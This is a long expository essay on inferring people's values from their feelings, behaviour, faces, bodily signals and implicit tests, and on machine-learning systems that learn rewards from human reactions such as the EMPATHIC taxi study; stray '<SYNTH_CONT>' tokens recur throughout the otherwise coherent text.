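This lets Wentworth and Lorell distinguish the two kinds of change. Growing old or having children alters a person's reward signals for a long time, so it is simplest to say that the person had one set of values and then another. Someone who thinks she wants power may instead find that she is squeamish about trampling on people to get it, and realise that she would have been just as squeamish at any earlier time. Her values have stayed the same, and she has corrected a mistake about them. The rush from a drug is more like a fault that turns half a television screen blue. The viewer knows that televisions break in this way and does not conclude that the object on the screen has changed colour. Wentworth and Lorell accept that someone's reward signals might not fit any consistent pattern, in which case there would be no values to find.

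But people can disagree about when feelings misrepresent values. One reader imagined loving to sing but finding it meaningless when ill. Either the illness is distorting her feelings, or she values singing only when she is well, and both descriptions fit everything she feels. Wentworth conceded that the evidence sometimes cannot settle such questions. He compared values to the temperature in a statistical model of a gas. Even someone who knows the speed of every particle remains slightly uncertain about the temperature. Two people with the same feelings might reach different conclusions about their values because they started from different assumptions.

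The comparison with a gas understates the problem, because almost any reasonable starting assumption about a gas leads to nearly the same temperature. But when considering Nozick's experience machine, two people who had had the same feelings all their lives could disagree about whether they valued anything besides experiences, and on Wentworth's account neither would be mistaken.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, raised a related objection, with drugs as the example. Some people who feel a drug rush think it has hijacked their brain, while others think the drug is wonderful and plan to take more. Byrnes suggests that which view they take depends on how they feel about the idea of themselves taking the drug. If so, a person uses one feeling to decide whether another is reliable.

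### What feels good to imagine

In these essays, feelings are evidence of values. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth (2025) makes the stronger claim that people's values are, roughly, the "yumminess" or yearning they feel when they imagine something. His own include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. He contrasts values with "Goodness", meaning whatever people tell one another they ought to value. He thinks Goodness can make people miserable, for example when a gay man lives among people who condemn his attraction to men. The man still feels the attraction, but he also feels ashamed or alone.

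In the discussion, Wentworth explained that people value the things in the world that cause their feelings, not the feelings themselves. He does not recommend doing whatever feels good at the time, because someone who did that might end up broke, in prison or without friends, and so get less of what they value.

One reader objected that this treats the gay man like a heroin addict, who longs for heroin more than for anything else. If longing shows what someone values, both men have values that conflict with what others call good. The reader thinks they differ in what they want to want. In the reader's view, an addict who hates his craving is right that he would rather not have it, but a gay man who hates his attraction to men is mistaken about what he would rather feel.

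Wentworth does not draw this distinction when he discusses heroin. He thinks drugs can overwrite people's values. People usually want to avoid this beforehand, but once it has happened, he sees no particular reason, from the person's own point of view, to undo it. His view fits an addict who is content to keep taking heroin, but not one who is trying to stop, whose cravings are the most likely to mislead an observer.

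Another reader asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals and whose only objections to it come from other people. Wentworth answered that the sadist might still have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends. But he accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. Many readers found this hard to accept, but it is less shocking as a claim about evidence, because the sadist's pleasure shows what he wants and Wentworth never offers it as a reason to think that torture is good. Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth said he would try to stop a sociopath who wanted to take advantage of other people.

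Feelings are also a poor guide to how people weigh one value against another. Someone may feel good at the thought of saving her son and also at the thought of saving ten strangers. One reader argued that nobody knows what she values until she considers having to choose. Comparing how good the two thoughts feel could mislead her, because the thought of saving ten strangers is unlikely to feel ten times as good as the thought of saving one, even to someone who thinks it is ten times as important. Another reader firmly believed in helping sick friends but felt only annoyance at the thought of driving across town with their groceries.

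The last objection is that a new relationship often feels more exciting than the same relationship ten years later, although by then it may matter far more to the person. Wentworth replied that people should distinguish what they value for itself from what they value as a means, and should plan for good feelings in the long run. This reply seems to miss the point, because few people regard a long marriage as a means to future excitement.

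Wentworth and Lorell's earlier view handles this case better. People seldom long for what they are confident of keeping, even when they value it, so a wife's lack of longing for her husband is only weak evidence that she doesn't value him. She would learn more by imagining that he had left her. The earlier view can also discount the addict's craving if there is other evidence that the craving is misleading. Neither correction is possible if values simply are what people long for.

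### Wanting and liking

"Yumminess" and "yearning" may not be the same kind of reaction. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the late 1980s that the brain produces wanting and liking by partly separate mechanisms. Liking is the pleasure of having something, while wanting, in his sense, is a pull towards it that can be strong even when a person has no conscious wish for it. Berridge concluded that the brain chemical dopamine mainly causes wanting, though many scientists had assumed it caused pleasure.

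Berridge measured liking in animals by their facial reactions. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Human babies make similar faces. In 1989 Berridge, Terry Robinson and Isabel Venier destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. But when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats made the same faces of enjoyment as healthy rats. They still seemed to like sugar, although they would do nothing to get it.

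Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found the opposite pattern in 1991. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, made rats eat eagerly, but they did not make more faces of enjoyment at sweet tastes, and some of them made more faces of disgust. This suggests that the stimulation did not work by making food more enjoyable. In a later study, mice bred to have extra dopamine ran more directly towards a sweet reward than ordinary mice did but showed no sign of liking it more. Other experiments did increase liking, by injecting opioid drugs into very small areas of the brain.

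Robinson and Berridge use this distinction to explain addiction. They theorize that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive, so addicts can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or less. The theory fits the finding that some patients with Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively when they take medicines that imitate dopamine.

If Berridge is right, neither wanting nor liking by itself shows what a person values. An addict's longing at the thought of heroin shows that he wants it, but it may be a poor guide even to whether he will enjoy it. The same could be true of someone who keeps going back to a companion chatbot. A person may also like something they do nothing to get, as the rats without dopamine did. And someone who both wants and likes a cigarette may still, on reflection, want to give up smoking. The animal evidence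 is limited too, because a rat's face shows how it responds to a taste but cannot prove that it feels pleasure. For this reason, Berridge often puts "liking" in quotation marks when he writes about rats.

Wanting can also change before an animal has any new experience of the thing it wants. Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, published an experiment in 2013 in which a lever came out of the wall just before rats received a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth. The rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although they had always found the salty water disgusting. If their wanting had depended on a stored average of past rewards, they would have stayed away.

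A reader of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* objected that rats' reward signals for salt change from bad to good when they are starved of it, but he thought it more helpful to say that the rats always value a stable balance in their bodies. Wentworth agreed that this would be the right description if it summarised the signals best. On this account, someone who recorded only the rats' disgust would have drawn the wrong conclusion about salt, even with perfect measurements, because the disgust depended on how much salt the rats already had.

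### Why behaviour is not enough

Perhaps an observer with enough data could avoid all these mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that data alone will not do. They suppose that an observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They call this complete pattern of behaviour a policy, π. The observer wants to explain it by a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which describes how the person gets from wants to actions, including any biases and weaknesses. An explanation fits if

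p(R) = π

The trouble is that for any R whatever, there is some p that makes this true. Huck's answer to the two men illustrates the problem:

| What Huck wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep Jim free | Sensibly |
| To return Jim to Miss Watson | Weakly, so that he gives in to his feelings |
| Nothing | He acts as he does whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does at every moment | Perfectly |
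| To have Jim caught | He always does what serves his aims worst |

With the details filled in, each row predicts that he will tell the men Jim is white. The second row is Huck's own explanation. The last simply reverses the first. If −p is a planner that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

This is worse than the degeneracy that inverse reinforcement learning faces even when people act rationally. In the rational case, an observer can rule out many reward functions by watching someone in more situations. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching more can't help.

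When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the whole policy. The third and fourth rows need hardly any more than that, so they are among the simplest possible. Reversing an explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so the first and last rows are almost as simple. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how serious they are, which takes a lot of extra information. For example, it would need to include details such as the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

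Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated, and they support this with informal arguments. They prove their results about the other explanations, assuming a reasonable choice of programming language. Even without the conjecture, an observer cannot use simplicity to determine whether Huck wants Jim free or caught.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting fairly rationally. Observers cannot derive these assumptions from behaviour alone.

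### The assumption behind reading a reaction

Emotional reactions do not solve the problem on their own. Huck's sickness in the canoe appears to rule out the idea that he wants Jim caught, but an observer who sees him turn pale has only recorded one more thing he does. If the policy includes every wince and blush, the same proof applies to it. Someone could still claim that Huck turns pale when he is about to get what he wants. Nobody would believe this, because everyone assumes that feeling sick at a prospect is a sign of not wanting it.

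The calculation about escamoles relied on a similar assumption, that the eater was more likely to feel disgust if the dish conflicted with his values. If he had swapped the two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2, the same disgust would have lowered the probability of a conflict from 0.3 to about 0.09. Swapping them would be absurd, but he can't learn that from his disgust alone.

One candidate assumption in Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* is that when people say they regret something, they are right. Another is that strong emotions usually involve people's values, while small isolated quirks do not. Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of a sale. In the first, buyers offer more after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more because the seller has complimented them rather than insulted them. The third is the same as the second, except that the exchange is broadcast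 to the world. Armstrong would call the first a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between. The buyers' behaviour could be identical in all three, but we think people care about insults, especially public ones, and not about random numbers.

He suggests teaching AI systems to recognise the main human emotions, and the stories people tell about themselves, before the systems try to interpret what people say they value. He admits that this is vague, and that different people and cultures would fill in the details differently. A reader added that someone might simply enjoy being swayed by random numbers, in which case paying more would not be a mistake. He argued that ruling this out requires psychology as well as a record of choices.

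Sensible assumptions about what reactions reveal can conflict. Huck regrets helping Jim. If stated regret is accurate, he wanted to hand Jim over and failed. If strong sympathy shows what someone values, he wanted Jim to be free and did the right thing by his own values. Most readers prefer the second interpretation, but many of them also think slavery is wrong and would like Huck to agree. An observer who wants to know what Huck values has to set that wish aside. A better reason to discount his regret is that he says he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. His misery therefore does not show which choice he valued more.

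## How well do faces, bodies and implicit tests show what someone feels?

Readers of *Huckleberry Finn* know that Huck felt sick in the canoe because he tells them. An observer with only a camera would have to work it out in steps. The camera records patches of light, in which a person or a program identifies a facial movement, such as a scowl. From the scowl, the observer infers an emotion, such as anger, and then has to find out what the anger is about. A mistake at any step carries over to the next.

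Even measuring facial movements loses some information. Electrodes on the skin can detect muscle contractions too slight to see, but people tolerate only a few electrodes at a time. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) found 123 studies that used them. Most of these measured between one and six muscles, and none recorded faces in everyday life. Researchers more often use the Facial Action Coding System, in which people who have trained for weeks record visible movements, such as a raised brow, without interpreting them. Most of the disagreement is about the next step, inferring emotion from these movements.

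### Two different probabilities

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the common assumption that each emotion has its own expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. They looked at anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They distinguish how often angry people scowl, which experiments mostly measure, from how often scowling people are angry, which an observer wants to know.

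In a typical experiment, researchers show people something that should arouse an emotion, such as a film clip, ask them what they feel and record their faces. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined the results of many such studies. On average, people who felt an emotion showed the complete predicted expression about 13 per cent of the time, and at least part of it 23 per cent of the time. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

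If these averages are right, an observer should conclude very little from the absence of a scowl. How much a scowl shows depends on how often people scowl when they are not angry, and most studies do not report this. Suppose a woman is angry 5 per cent of the time and scowls in 13 per cent of her angry moments. The other numbers in the first column are invented too:

| How often she scowls when not angry | Likelihood ratio of a scowl | Chance she is angry if she scowls | Chance she is angry if she does not |
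|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 41% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.6 | 12% | 4.6% |
| 13% | 1 | 5% | 5% |

Even a rare scowl can be strong evidence, as with the listener's wince. The studies that Durán and Fernández-Dols combined don't show which row is closest to the truth. The right row probably differs between people, and someone who scowls whenever she concentrates, for example, belongs near the bottom.

People can smile without being happy. This is true even of the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many psychologists have thought reveals real happiness. People can make one deliberately, and they often do so to be friendly or to show submission. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 out of 55 and 25 out of 119 produced a Duchenne smile. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. Interacting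 with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. *Anger and Sadness Expressions Situated in Both Positive and Negative Contexts* gives examples of people who look sad or angry when they are happy, such as parents who weep with joy at a birth and footballers who seem to be in a violent rage after winning.

Other psychologists think Durán and Fernández-Dols drew the wrong conclusion from their own numbers. According to *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), the association they found is as much as 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. The critics argue that it would be even larger if the main analyses had included studies that compare the same person at different times and had counted amusement as happiness.

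The two sides are partly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and expressions are connected, but it means that differences in expression account for only about 9 per cent (0.30 squared) of the variation in how strongly people say they feel. Someone could learn a lot about whether films about injustice make audiences angry by looking at several hundred faces, but could easily be wrong about whether one listener is angry at J.'s neighbour.

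### Posed faces and faces around the world

The idea that faces are easy to read comes in large part from posed photographs. When asked to show what they look like angry or afraid, people make the predicted faces much more consistently than they do during real emotions. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people may be acting out their beliefs about expressions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers photographed actors portraying a range of scenarios. Even for these professionals, the link between poses and emotions was moderate at best, well below what an observer would need to infer an emotion confidently. The poses were also less specific to one emotion in the most intense scenarios. A program trained on posed faces may therefore learn what people think anger looks like.

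Some of the best-known evidence that expressions are universal also comes from posed expressions. Paul Ekman, the psychologist most closely associated with the idea, worked with the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in the 1960s. He had them listen to short stories and show how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. American students then watched videos of nine of them and chose which of six emotions each face showed. The students were right 73 per cent of the time for happiness and 51 per cent for anger, but only 18 per cent for fear, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. In more recent work, Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, took the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear to be a threat. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research, they could find no study that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of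 people in small, remote societies during emotional events.

*Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes a much larger study of faces outside the laboratory, and its results favour universality. People without special training labelled expressions in video clips, using 28 categories such as amusement and awe. The researchers trained a neural network on these labels and kept the 16 expressions it recognised best. They then applied it to three million public videos filmed on phones, and used a second network to identify the occasion, such as a wedding or a sporting event. Expressions that viewers associate with awe were more common in videos with fireworks, and those associated with triumph at sporting events.

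The second network might have used people's faces to identify the occasion, which would have made the result circular. To check, the researchers analysed another three million videos, identifying the occasion only from the written title and description, and found the same pattern. They grouped 144 countries into 12 regions, which shared about 70 per cent of the associations between expressions and occasions. Neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones.

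The 70 per cent figure measures how similar the regions are, not how often someone could guess an occasion or a feeling from a face. The researchers did not ask the people in the videos what they felt. The same pattern would appear if wedding guests everywhere smiled out of politeness as well as joy. People may also choose to film and share the most expressive moments. The study is good evidence that expressions go with similar situations in different cultures, which the laboratory studies could not show. It does not contradict the finding that a single facial expression is a weak guide to what a person feels.

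### What counts as a correct answer?

To test whether a face shows an emotion, researchers need another way to know the emotion is there. They can ask the person, assume that a frightening film frightened them, or ask other people to judge. Barrett and colleagues note that all of these rely on human judgement, so what researchers call accuracy is agreement with those judgements. If a program scores 95 per cent on a set of labelled photographs, it agrees with the people who labelled them 95 per cent of the time. If those people mistook polite smiles for happy ones, the program will have learned to do the same, and those mistakes will count as correct answers.

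Asking people is usually the best of these methods for finding out what they feel. When a sensor reading conflicts with what someone says, the conflict alone doesn't show that the sensor is more accurate. If a sensor classifies a woman's face as angry but she says she isn't angry, she may be hiding her anger or the sensor may be wrong, and we need more evidence to tell which.

### What the body adds

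A heartbeat is harder to fake than a smile because the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, breathing and sweat glands, mostly works without deliberate control. If each emotion had its own pattern of bodily changes, sensors might identify emotions that people conceal. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested for such patterns by combining 202 studies in which researchers aroused emotions in a total of 8,443 adults. The table gives the average rise from each person's resting state, in standard deviations. A skin conductance response is a brief increase in how well the skin conducts electricity, caused by sweat.

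| Emotion aroused | Heart rate | Skin conductance response |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| None (neutral) | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Skin conductance rose by a similar amount for all five emotions, so it can help show that something has affected a person, but not whether they liked it. On average, heart rate differs between disgust and anger, but the results for anger and fear varied widely between studies. None of the average changes was specific to a single emotion.

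A combination of bodily measures might still distinguish one emotion from another. Siegel and colleagues trained a program to recognise patterns across many such measures. It picked the right one of the table's six categories 31.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent by chance. It did best on anger, which it identified about half the time, but it also frequently mistook other emotions for anger.

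But this was a hard test for the program. It used the average results of each study, and more than half of the measurements were missing, so the researchers had to estimate them. A system that had recorded one person for months might be better at recognising that person's anger. It would need many examples labelled with what the person felt, and those labels would presumably have to come from asking the person.

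Barrett co-wrote both this analysis and the review of facial expressions, and the results fit her own theory, which holds that the instances of any emotion vary with the situation. Heather Lench and two colleagues read similar evidence differently in a 2011 meta-analysis, which they thought supported distinct basic emotions. *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (2013), by Lindquist, Siegel, Barrett and colleagues, disputed it. An online review of Barrett's work, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, concludes that she and Ekman are each right to reject the view they attribute to the other, and disagree much less than they think. Someone who wants to use a heart-rate monitor does not have to settle the theory, because even if anger has a single biological basis, the monitor will not identify it reliably unless anger has a distinctive effect on the heart.

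### Sweating before a bad choice

A bodily response might be useful without revealing a specific emotion, if it shows that something is bad before the person can say so. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 1997 experiment in which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and two colleagues asked people to draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks paid 100 dollars of play money on every card, but occasional large losses meant that players lost an average of 25 dollars per card. The other two paid only 50 dollars per card but had smaller losses, so players gained an average of 25 dollars per card. The players did not know this at the start.

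The researchers interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every 10, to ask what players knew and how they felt about the game. They reported that before players could explain which decks were bad, they began to avoid those decks and to sweat more when about to draw from them. The researchers took this to support Damasio's "somatic marker" hypothesis that bodily responses to possible choices help people decide, sometimes unconsciously.

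Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions were too vague. A player with a tentative idea about a deck might not mention it when asked to say everything she knows about the game. They gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a more detailed questionnaire. It asked students to rate each deck, estimate what it paid and how often it took money away, and say which deck they would choose if they could use only one from then on.

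The detailed questions revealed much more knowledge. At every interruption, most players could identify one of the decks that had been best for them so far, and nearly everyone who was choosing well could give estimates that justified the choice. Players knew which decks were good more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were still exploring or liked taking risks. Maia and McClelland also noticed that the decks that are bad in the long run pay better at the beginning, so a player who draws from them early is not yet making a mistake, given what she has seen.

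In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that Maia and McClelland had not measured skin conductance or tested patients with brain damage, as the original team had. They added that people often know what is best and do something else, and that emotion could help turn knowledge into action whether or not the process is conscious. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it gives up the idea that made the experiment so striking, that players' bodies responded differently to good and bad decks before the players knew which were good. A later experiment that measured both bodily responses and knowledge found no such early difference in anticipatory responses.

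Another, simpler explanation for the sweating is that players may have been responding to the size of the stakes, since the bad decks had larger wins and larger losses. In 2002, Ian Tomb and colleagues rearranged the game so that the good decks had the larger amounts, and players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks. An observer who took sweat as a warning would have steered them away from the good decks.

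### The Implicit Association Test

Implicit tests measure how fast people respond, rather than relying on what they say they feel. The most widely used is the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. In a version about race, participants use two keys to sort faces and words as quickly as they can. For part of the test, they press one key for white faces and pleasant words, and the other for Black faces and unpleasant words. Then the pairings switch, so that Black faces share a key with pleasant words.

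The usual score, called D, is the difference between a person's average times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of that person's times. Someone who averages 750 milliseconds with one pairing and 900 with the other, with a standard deviation of 300, has a D of (900 − 750)/300, or 0.5. A score like this measures a difference in speed, though researchers often describe it as an automatic preference for white people.

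Scores on implicit tests are not very stable. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Calvin Lai found that the same people's scores on two occasions had an average correlation of about 0.5. If someone scores one standard deviation above average today, the best guess for next time is half a standard deviation above average. Scores are therefore too unstable to support firm conclusions about one person, although the average for a large group can be much steadier.

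The link to behaviour is weak as well. In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues estimated the average correlation between test scores and behaviour or judgements at 0.27. Later analyses focused on behaviour towards social groups and found lower correlations, about 0.15 in work by Frederick Oswald and colleagues in 2013 and about 0.10 in work by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues in 2019, with results that differed widely between studies. A correlation of 0.10 could still matter across millions of decisions, but it is little help in predicting what a particular person will do.

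Psychologists also disagree about whether the test measures people's own attitudes or associations they have absorbed from their culture. In a 2001 study by Andrew Karpinski and James Hilton, people's stated attitudes towards apples and candy bars predicted which one they took, but their test scores did not. Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock asked in 2004 whether the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson would "fail" the test, since he could hardly avoid knowing the stereotypes about Black Americans. Eric Uhlmann and colleagues taught people to associate an invented group, the Noffians, with being oppressed. They then showed more negative associations with Noffians, although people may link a group with suffering because they sympathise with it.

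Defenders of the test answer that an association can affect quick decisions wherever it came from, even if the person disagrees with it. That may be right, but then the score is much better evidence of what might influence someone than of what she values. If nearly everyone in a society picks up the same association, people who endorse it and people who reject it will often get similar scores.

### What the situation adds

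People usually know what has just happened when they read someone's face, and this changes how much they can learn. In the earlier example, the woman was angry 5 per cent of the time, and a scowl, with a likelihood ratio of only 2.6, raised the chance that she was angry to 12 per cent. If an observer knows that a colleague has just insulted her, they might put the chance at 60 per cent before looking at her face. A scowl then raises it to about 80 per cent, assuming that the insult does not change how often she scowls when she is angry or when she isn't. Most of the observer's confidence comes from knowing about the insult.

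Desmond Ong, Jamil Zaki and Noah Goodman studied this kind of reasoning in 2015. Participants watched characters spin a wheel for money and judged how they felt. They expected a character's happiness to depend both on the amount she won and on how it compared with what she could have expected, so the same prize could please one character and disappoint another. When participants saw a character's face as well as her prize, they combined the two roughly as probability theory recommends:

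P(emotion, given face and prize) ∝ P(emotion, given face) × P(emotion, given prize) / P(emotion)

The division prevents them from counting twice how common the emotion is to begin with.

Observers can also infer what a person wants from an emotional reaction. Yang Wu and colleagues (2018) showed people how a character reacted to an event and asked what she had wanted and expected. Throughout the study, participants could infer what she wanted, but to infer what she had expected, they generally also needed to see her reaction to the expected outcome. A model based on Bayes' rule closely matched their answers, with correlations of at least 0.95.

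J.'s face could be informative in the same way. Suppose he brightened when his neighbour first mentioned the diving course, and his face fell when he heard that the neighbour had gone alone. The two reactions suggest that he wanted to go and thought he might be invited. An observer who saw only his face fall, and didn't know about the course, might just as easily conclude that his back was sore after a day on the roof.

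Sean Dae Houlihan and colleagues (2023) built a model for a more complicated case, a television game in which two players each secretly choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model uses a player's choice to estimate how much the player cares about money, fairness and reputation, and what the player expected the other to do. It then predicts 20 emotions, including guilt, envy and relief, by comparing the outcome with those wishes and expectations. A version in which players cared only about money matched observers' predictions less well.

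These experiments show how people interpret emotions, and the models are judged by how well they match those interpretations, so the results do not show that the people are right. The characters in the first two experiments were fictional, and the standard in the third was what observers thought the players would feel. The models also rely on assumptions that people bring to the task, such as that someone who gets what she wants will be pleased. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that nobody could derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. A player who has learned to hide her delight in front of cameras would mislead an observer who did not know this.

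AI systems have become good at this sort of reasoning when they are given a description of the situation. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and two colleagues gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence, with questions about what a person in a short story probably feels or how best to handle someone's emotions. The models answered 81 per cent correctly on average, compared with 56 per cent for the people in earlier studies, and more capable models have appeared since. But the stories state what happened, and the correct answers come from experts and theories of emotion. A silent video of the listener's wince would not show a model whether she had just heard about the diving course or burned her tongue on her tea.

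## What have machines learned from people's reactions?

A program can learn more from a wince if it also has a record of what happened just before it. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a general method for learning a task from implicit feedback. First, people watch a machine do a task whose rewards the researchers already know, and a neural network learns which reactions go with which rewards. Then the researchers apply the network to the reactions of people watching a machine that has no access to its rewards, and the network's estimates replace the missing rewards.

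### A taxi that earned money for its audience

The training task was a computer game in which a bus called Robotaxi drove around a grid of 64 squares. It gained 6 dollars for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen observers, mostly computer science students, each started with 12 dollars in poker chips and paid 4 dollars to lease the taxi for each of three sessions. The researchers added or took away chips according to the taxi's score and exchanged the chips for a gift card at the end, so they had good reason to think the observers wanted the taxi to score well.

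Cui and colleagues had the taxi choose at random, after each collision or pickup, whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, so observers saw plenty of success and failure. The researchers told the observers only that their reactions were being recorded for research. In several earlier studies, researchers had asked people to teach a machine with their facial expressions, which makes those expressions more like explicit feedback.

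Before relying on a network, six of the researchers tried to read the faces themselves. They watched each participant's face beside a version of the game in which coloured blocks hid the objects, then ranked the three kinds of object by value. Their score was a rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing averages 0. The six averaged 0.21, or about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order. Only the best, who scored 0.57, did clearly better than chance, and one did worse than guessing.

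Existing software extracted facial movements and head positions from the video. The network used a few seconds of this data to estimate the probabilities that the reward had been +6, −1 or −5. It received no information about the game, so the researchers could try it on other tasks. They also labelled seven gestures by hand to help train the network. Nods tended to follow good events and frowns bad ones. Smiles were common but did not clearly go with either good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval.

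### From faces to a ranking

When the taxi hits something, the program knows what it hit but not what that is worth. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects. The program starts by treating all six as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each event:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

Here m is one of the six assignments, q is the event and x is the observer's reaction. For each assignment, the program uses the network's probability for the object's reward under that assignment.

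Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, and from the observer's face the network gives probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5. The taxi then hits a parked car, and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With these invented numbers, the program would reach the following estimates:

| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Product of the two probabilities | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
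| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 34% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 27% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 21% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 11% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 4% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 3% |

Two ambiguous reactions have raised the probability of the correct assignment (the first row) from 17 to 34 per cent. Over a whole session, many weak reactions can add up to a fairly confident answer.

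The second row, which confuses roadblocks with parked cars, is still close behind. The real program also had trouble telling the two apart, because people reacted similarly to losing 1 dollar and losing 5. The confusion does little harm in this game, since a taxi that accepts either row will head for passengers.

### How well EMPATHIC worked

The researchers held back one session from each of the 17 participants to test the network. It ranked the objects better than chance (p = 0.0024, meaning random guessing would do this well about once in 400 attempts). But the training data included the same people's other sessions, so this result does not show that the network would work on a stranger's face.

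A live test used new people. Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, the researchers recruited ten friends and ran the test at home, without paying them. The taxi updated its estimates from each friend's face during a single session and drove accordingly. In nine of the ten sessions it did better than a taxi driving at random, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best driving. Random driving is easy to beat, and ten informal sessions are not many. Still, reactions can apparently be useful even when people have no money at stake.

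Fourteen of the original participants also watched a real robot arm sort objects. It earned 2 dollars for putting a can in the recycling bin and lost 1 dollar for putting anything else there. The researchers used the network trained on reactions to the taxi to score each of eight arm movements by how positive people's faces were. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true rewards (p = 0.034). This is the best evidence that the network had learned something about approval in general rather than about one game. The result depended on averaging across participants, though, and the same people had supplied the training data.

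### Pulses, sketches and conversations

Other researchers had already trained machines on bodily and facial reactions. In 2018, Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor measured the pulse of people driving in a simulator. Blood vessels near the skin narrow when a person feels threatened, which makes each pulse wave smaller. They trained a network to predict this response from the view of the road, then gave a driving program extra reward for avoiding situations in which the network predicted alarm. The program learned faster and crashed less often while learning. Drivers become alarmed as they approach a wall, so the extra reward can guide the program before it crashes, whereas an ordinary penalty comes only afterward.

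Driving suits this method well because nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash, and drivers' alarm usually matches the danger. A later system by Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor favoured actions that seemed likely to make people smile, which helped it explore. Smiles are a less certain sign of success, given what Cui and colleagues found about them.

Also in 2018, Natasha Jaques and colleagues recorded the faces of people looking at sketches that a neural network had drawn. They adjusted the network to produce sketches that they predicted would get more positive expressions. In later tests, people rated the new sketches more highly and showed more positive expressions. Nobody had decided in advance which sketches were good, so the reactions seem to have revealed something about taste, although liking a drawing for a moment is a modest kind of value.

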